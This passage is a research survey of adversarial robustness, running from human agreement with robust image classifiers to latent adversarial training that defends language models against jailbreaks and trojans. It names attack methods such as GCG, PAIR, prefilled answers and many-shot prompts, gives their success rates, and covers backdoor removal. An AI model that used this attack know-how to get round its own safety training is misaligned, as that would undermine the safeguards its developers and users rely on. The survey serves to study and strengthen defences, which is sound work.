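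Sixty people each judged 168 images, choosing between the two classes, and every image received ten answers. The researchers scored each of the four classifiers on the images designed to make it disagree with another. ResNet-101 matched people's answers 51.3% of the time, ConvNeXt-L 50.8%, Swin-L 49.3% and ViT-B 48.6%. The majority answer of the other nine people who judged an image matched the tenth person's choice 85% to 87% of the time.

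The four scores had to average 50%. On each image, the two classifiers chose different classes and the person had to pick one of them, so each answer matched exactly one classifier. The result is informative only because the scores were close to each other. If one classifier had shared people's categories, it could have scored about 86%, leaving the other three to average about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed with simulated participants that a classifier could have scored this high. None of the four scored close to that, even on images where all ten people gave the same answer.

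Classifiers that weren't used to make the images provide stronger evidence, because the design doesn't fix their average. The researchers tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench on the same images.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Four generating classifiers with people, on images made to divide them | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four with people, on images made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
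| 17 other robust models with people | 60.7–73.2%, mean 67.3% |
| Pairs of those 17 models with each other | mean 67.2% |
| Pairs of people with each other | mean 81.3% |

Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the 17 models were about 17 points above chance, while pairs of people were about 31 points above it. The 14-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0. The models also agreed with one another no more than they agreed with people, so robust networks don't seem to share an alternative set of categories on these images. They make different mistakes from one another, which is consistent with the results from Feather and colleagues' metamers.

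The 67.3% agreement with people applies only to images the search chose. Whatever each image is taken to show, at least one robust classifier had already mislabeled it, and similar models may share some of that classifier's mistakes. Agreement would be much higher on ordinary photographs. The comparison also includes no standard networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought these models closer to people. Golan and colleagues' older result suggests that it did, at least for small images.

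Among the 17 models, robust accuracy had no significant relationship with human agreement. A sample this small could miss a moderate relationship, but Feather and colleagues also found no significant relationship for metamers. Reznik and colleagues point out that the adversarial training objective constrains labels only near natural images, and their generated pictures are not near natural images.

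This is compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' finding that robust networks can be used to alter images so that people see a dog. If networks and people use many of the same features but weigh them differently, they will agree about clear cases, but a search can find mixed cases on which they disagree. The type of training may also matter. The classifiers in Reznik and colleagues' experiment were all ℓ∞-trained, while Gaziv and colleagues used mainly ℓ2-trained networks and found that ℓ∞-trained ones were significantly worse at steering people towards a chosen class.

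### The debate over "squiggles"

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 online essay, discusses Gaziv and colleagues' experiment as part of an argument about whether neural networks can learn human concepts at all. The essay revisits a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers. Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained on human labels would always contain "weird squiggles", places where the learned boundary differs from the intended one in ways a powerful search can find. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work, given enough capacity and data. The disagreement matters for safety because an AI that searches for plans a learned model rates highly might find bad plans that the model overrates.

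The essay illustrates squiggles with an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two nested spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. The network made no errors on 10 million random test points, but its boundary was an ellipsoid that cut through the spheres in places, so a search could find misclassified points. The essay still takes Gaziv and colleagues' result as a sign that squiggles can be removed, because attacks on a robust network also worked on people.

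Some commenters expected scale to help. One argued that networks and human vision become more alike as both grow, citing a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters that classified objects by shape in 87% of cases where shape and texture conflicted, compared with 96% for people. Another asked whether the model's size had caused this or its designers had aimed for it, and whether the likeness extends to unfamiliar images. Feather and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. They found that neither training that reduced reliance on texture nor training on much larger datasets made metamers more recognisable, although they tested no model as large as that transformer.

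In a separate exchange, a sceptic questioned whether real categories have boundaries that a network could learn. The sceptic argued that a tiny change to a business plan can decide whether the business is profitable, so the true boundary may be too intricate for any classifier to follow under attack. The reply was that an intricate boundary still exists, and that a network's errors needn't fall where the boundary is intricate. The reply seems right for animals and vehicles. People gave consistent answers to most of Reznik and colleagues' images, so there was a boundary to learn, but the robust networks had learned a different one.

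The most serious objection was that adversarial training corrects particular failures without fixing their cause. It needs a list of allowed attacks and a correct label for each attacked input, and it avoids labelling each one by hand by assuming that everything near a labelled example belongs to the same class. A capable search wouldn't stay near the labelled examples. Asking people to label whatever it finds would be slow, and Gaziv and colleagues had just shown that people can be misled too. The later evidence supports this objection more than it supports the essay's optimism. In Tramèr and colleagues' digits, the assumption about labels fails even inside the perturbation ball, and adversarial training supplied no labels for Reznik and colleagues' generated images.

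## Training against perturbations inside the network

Ordinary adversarial training perturbs only the input. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019), Kumari, Singh and colleagues took image networks trained this way and directly perturbed their hidden activations. The networks resisted input attacks fairly well, but small changes to their hidden layers easily changed their predicted labels.

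The researchers split each network at a hidden layer, so that an earlier part f turns the image into activations and a later part g turns those into class scores. They used PGD to perturb f(x), then used g to compute the label. They made the perturbation budget at each layer proportional to the largest change that an ordinary adversarial image caused in any one activation, averaged over the test set.

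On all five datasets that Kumari and colleagues tried, accuracy was lower under these hidden-layer attacks than under attacks on the input. It generally fell as the attacked layer got deeper, then rose somewhat in the last few layers. They also estimated how strongly each part of the network amplifies small changes. The robust networks as a whole amplified changes less than standard ones, but their later parts showed no such pattern. This fits Shafahi and colleagues' finding that robustness depends on stable features from earlier layers. If the early layers keep the activations steady, training does little to make the later layers tolerate changes.

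### Activations that no image produces

A hidden-layer attack can create activations that no allowed input produces. In the two-unit bird network, the label stays "cardinal" as long as h₁ is above 6.5. The clean image gives h₁ a value of 8, and the allowed pixel changes keep it between 7.2 and 8.8. Subtracting 2 from h₁ lowers it to 6 and flips the label, which no allowed image can do. Subtracting 9 gives −1, which no image can produce because a ReLU unit never outputs a negative number.

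The budget used by Kumari and colleagues can make this difference large. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations, and a real attack changes one of them by 1 and the others by 0.1. The activation vector then moves an ℓ2 distance of 3.3. A hidden-layer attacker who may change every activation by 1 can move it 31.6.

Another experiment in the same paper tested how much of the hidden-layer weakness an input attack can exploit. The attack found a harmful perturbation at a hidden layer, then searched for an allowed image that reproduced the perturbed activations. Accuracy under this attack was 47.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.4% under ordinary ten-step PGD, and 90.8% on MNIST, compared with 92.5% under 100-step PGD. The search therefore failed to exploit most of the hidden-layer weakness, so that weakness is poor evidence that an attacker who can change only the pixels can disturb the network's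 concepts.

### The fine-tuning remedy

Training against hidden-layer attacks still improved robustness to input attacks. Kumari and colleagues took networks that were already robust and trained them for one to five more passes through the data. They used a weighted sum of the loss under an input attack and the loss under a hidden-layer attack. For comparison, they gave the same networks additional standard adversarial training.

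| Dataset | PGD accuracy, extra ordinary training | PGD accuracy, latent training | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.1% | 53.8% | +0.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.7% | 27.0% | +0.6 points |
| SVHN | 54.6% | 60.2% | −0.2 points |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.5% | 22.0% | −2.0 points |
| MNIST | 93.8% | 94.2% | 0.0 points |

Adding random noise to the hidden layer had little effect, so the gain depended on choosing the perturbations adversarially. The CIFAR-10 network also did better against attacks that use no gradients, which makes masked gradients a less likely explanation of the gain. However, the table gives the best layer for each dataset, and the study predates AutoAttack.

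### What the latent objective rewards

Latent adversarial training, in its basic form, minimises

E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)]

The loop is the same as in ordinary adversarial training, except that PGD perturbs the activations f(x) at a chosen layer instead of the input. It does this before each weight update and keeps the perturbed activations within a norm ball around the original ones.

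*Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) defines the objective for any set of layers and counts the input as layer 0, so ordinary adversarial training is a special case.

If the chosen layer is the last hidden one and the norm is ℓ2, the margin bound gives the worst case exactly. The perturbation reduces the margin over class j by up to εW, where W is the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. Training therefore rewards margins that are large compared with εW, so the representation can move further before the label changes. It doesn't directly reward reducing r, the distance that an input attack moves the representation, and the robustness of a probe that reads wing colour from that layer depends on r.

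The network can lower this loss without becoming more robust to any input. Doubling every activation and halving the head's weights leaves the class scores unchanged, so input attacks succeed as often as before. But it also halves W, so a hidden perturbation of fixed length changes the scores half as much. Kumari and colleagues' method limits this problem because it keeps recomputing the perturbation budget from how far adversarial images move the activations.

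The loss also still ignores h₂ in the two-unit network, so latent training leaves the wing reading as fragile as input training does.

### Which layer to perturb

In Kumari and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the best layer to perturb was an intermediate one. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues proposed a general rule for choosing the layer in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (ICML 2025). The rule is based on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables needed to describe a layer's activations on real inputs. For example, a layer with 768 activations might have an intrinsic dimension of 20, so its activations on real inputs would lie on a 20-dimensional surface. A random perturbation would then have only about 3% of its squared length along that surface.

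In their explanation, training on perturbations that leave the surface improves robustness, while training on perturbations along it improves accuracy on clean data. Perturbations off the surface are more common when the surface's intrinsic dimension is low relative to the layer's width. This ratio is lowest in the early layers of image networks and of language models that generate text, and in the late layers of encoder models such as BERT, which turn a text into a representation for tasks like classification.

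The rule worked well for BERT. *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (2024), an earlier version of the work, tested a classifier of Yelp reviews against three attacks that replace words. The standard model averaged 8.0% accuracy under these attacks. A method that perturbs the first layer reached 10.6%, and perturbing the last representation reached 75.9%, with clean accuracy unchanged at 97.0%.

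Those BERT results are also an unusually clear case of label robustness improving without concept robustness. The researchers froze every layer before the perturbed one and trained only the classifier on top, so a probe on the frozen representation would give the same output for every text before and after training. The label still became much harder to change. Some of this gain may be an artefact, because these attacks use changes in the classifier's confidence to choose words, and a classifier that is always extremely confident gives them little information.

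The rule favours the first layer in image networks, but Kumari and colleagues gained robustness by adding perturbations at deeper layers. Intrinsic dimension is probably only one of several factors that determine the best layer.

### Language models and discrete tokens

An attacker can't change a token by a small amount, so finding the worst prompt for a language model means searching an enormous number of combinations of tokens. R2D2, the first method to make adversarial training work against several attacks on language models, used a search called GCG. It needed about 2,570 forward and backward passes for each adversarial prompt, according to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024).

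They instead ran PGD on the token embeddings, the input vectors that Elimadi also perturbed in GPT-2. Ten steps of this need only 20 passes. The perturbed vectors generally match no real token, so it was unclear whether the resulting robustness would carry over to text attacks.

The training data paired each harmful request with a fixed refusal and a harmful answer. The attack made the harmful answer more likely, and training then made it less likely and the refusal more likely. Across five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, this substantially improved robustness to text attacks. One such attack, PAIR, uses another language model to rewrite the request. It succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr-7B trained this way, compared with 40% after R2D2. A variant for Phi-3-mini withstood every attack tried, but the tests used 40 harmful requests and could have missed a true success rate of several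 percent. Fine-tuning a model in the same way without the attack did not improve robustness.

The trained models had often learned the wording of the training requests instead of their harmfulness. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it likewise answered a dangerous request only when it was phrased politely. Xhonneux and colleagues saw this pattern in their own models, although theirs refused far fewer harmless requests. A model with a stable concept of harm would have answered the story request and refused the dangerous one in either wording.

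*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a reason why training on embedding attacks helps against text attacks. For simplified linear transformers, it proves that a bound on the error under token attacks falls as the embedding perturbations used in training get larger. Both the theory and the experiments it explains cover the model's output.

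### Failures that nobody anticipated

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) treated the unreachable activations as an advantage, because developers can't find every input that makes a model fail, and a perturbation inside the network may trigger the same failure without such an input. The researchers clipped the perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch to keep them plausible.

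They gave each model trojans, which are hidden rules that make a particular trigger produce a wrong output. Then they fine-tuned the models on clean data, which contained none of the triggers, while attacking the input (or, for text, the embeddings), attacking a hidden layer, or adding random perturbations to a hidden layer.

The clearest gains from latent training were on an ImageNet ResNet-50, tested against 18 kinds of attack not used in training. The measure was the area under a curve of the best available trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than input training did, both for the unfamiliar attacks and for trojans triggered by a small patch. For trojans triggered by natural features of a picture, the advantage was 1.5%. Most versions of the network given ordinary adversarial training became more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks.

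The language results were weaker. With a DeBERTa classifier trained to detect descriptions of injuries, latent training's advantage was about 1% for both human-written attacks and trojans. With Llama-2-7B-chat, latent training removed trojans better on one dataset and embedding training on another, although the trojans were the same. Some settings of every method made the trojans more entrenched. Casper and colleagues also report that latent training depends heavily on the chosen layer and that they know of no principled way to set the perturbation size.

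### Aiming the perturbation at one behaviour

In those experiments, the attacker raised the loss on the right answer in any way it could. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed it at a specific unwanted answer ỹ. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, writes the attacker's goal as

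maximise L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

The perturbation thus makes the refusal y less likely and the harmful answer ỹ more likely, and training does the opposite. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, only at prompt positions. They combined this with embedding attacks and compared it with plain refusal training, which uses the same kind of data without an attack. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. The rates for the two trained versions are averages over three training runs.

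| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The Llama-3 comparison can't separate the effect of the latent attacks from that of the embedding attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues did test embedding attacks alone on Llama-2-7B-chat, where adding latent attacks gave the best average robustness. That training used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2. They still got past the Llama-3 defence with prompts they found by hand.

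They also used targeted training to remove backdoors (also called trojans) without knowing the trigger, and to make models forget chosen knowledge. After forgetting, the models needed substantially more examples to relearn it. Knowledge that a model merely withholds should return quickly, so this is better evidence that training removed something than changed outputs on a fixed set of prompts would be. But a concept can't be robust if the model no longer represents it.

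### How latent training changes the representation of refusal

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared Llama-2-7B-chat with versions given embedding training and untargeted latent training at layer 4. They recorded the difference in activations for 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in these differences. They also measured how often each model still refused harmful requests under an attack on its internal representation of refusal.

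| Model | First direction | Second direction | Still refused under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Latent training | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Latent training concentrated about 75% of the variation in two directions, compared with 54% in the original model. Abbas and colleagues had expected the perturbations to spread the representation out. A concentrated representation need not be more stable, as with the simpler representations in the GPT-2 circuit experiment, and the results here were mixed. The latent-trained model did somewhat better than the original when the attack used measurements from the original model, but no better when it used measurements from the latent-trained model itself. Abbas and colleagues describe the latent-trained model as more vulnerable in the second case, but with 520 requests, the difference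 of 3.5 points could be due to chance. The advantage of embedding training is much too large to be due to chance.

The first two directions may partly encode subject matter rather than harmfulness, because the harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets and differed in topic. The experiment also covers only one model.

### A concept or one more protected behaviour

Like ordinary adversarial training, most of these methods protect an output, but against a wider range of perturbations. Their loss uses a class label or a preferred answer, whereas Sinha and colleagues' training uses a concept reading. Their tests also measure only labels and refusals. The refusals that depended on wording show that a protected behaviour can be narrower than the concept it seems to express.

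*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that earlier methods find only one kind of harmful answer for each prompt. It instead learns a set of perturbation directions that produce answers with different meanings from the same prompt, and trains the model against all of them. This covers more failures, but the method still relies on the model's answers.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes perturbing a model's hidden activations so that it agrees with an undesirable statement from a personality questionnaire, and training it to answer properly anyway. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that training on such traits, with a thousandth of the examples, makes a model about as robust to harmful requests as ordinary latent training does. Since the training never mentions the harms, the model can't simply have memorised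 which requests to refuse. The training may have made a general disposition more stable, which would be closer to a robust concept than anything in the refusal experiments, but a general increase in caution could produce the same result.

To avoid unreachable activations, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes replacing the norm ball with an adversary made from the model's own early layers. These layers learn to get around the defence in the middle layers while keeping the model working normally on other tasks, so their perturbations should resemble activations that a functioning model could produce. So far, only brief, informal experiments support using this adversary on its own.
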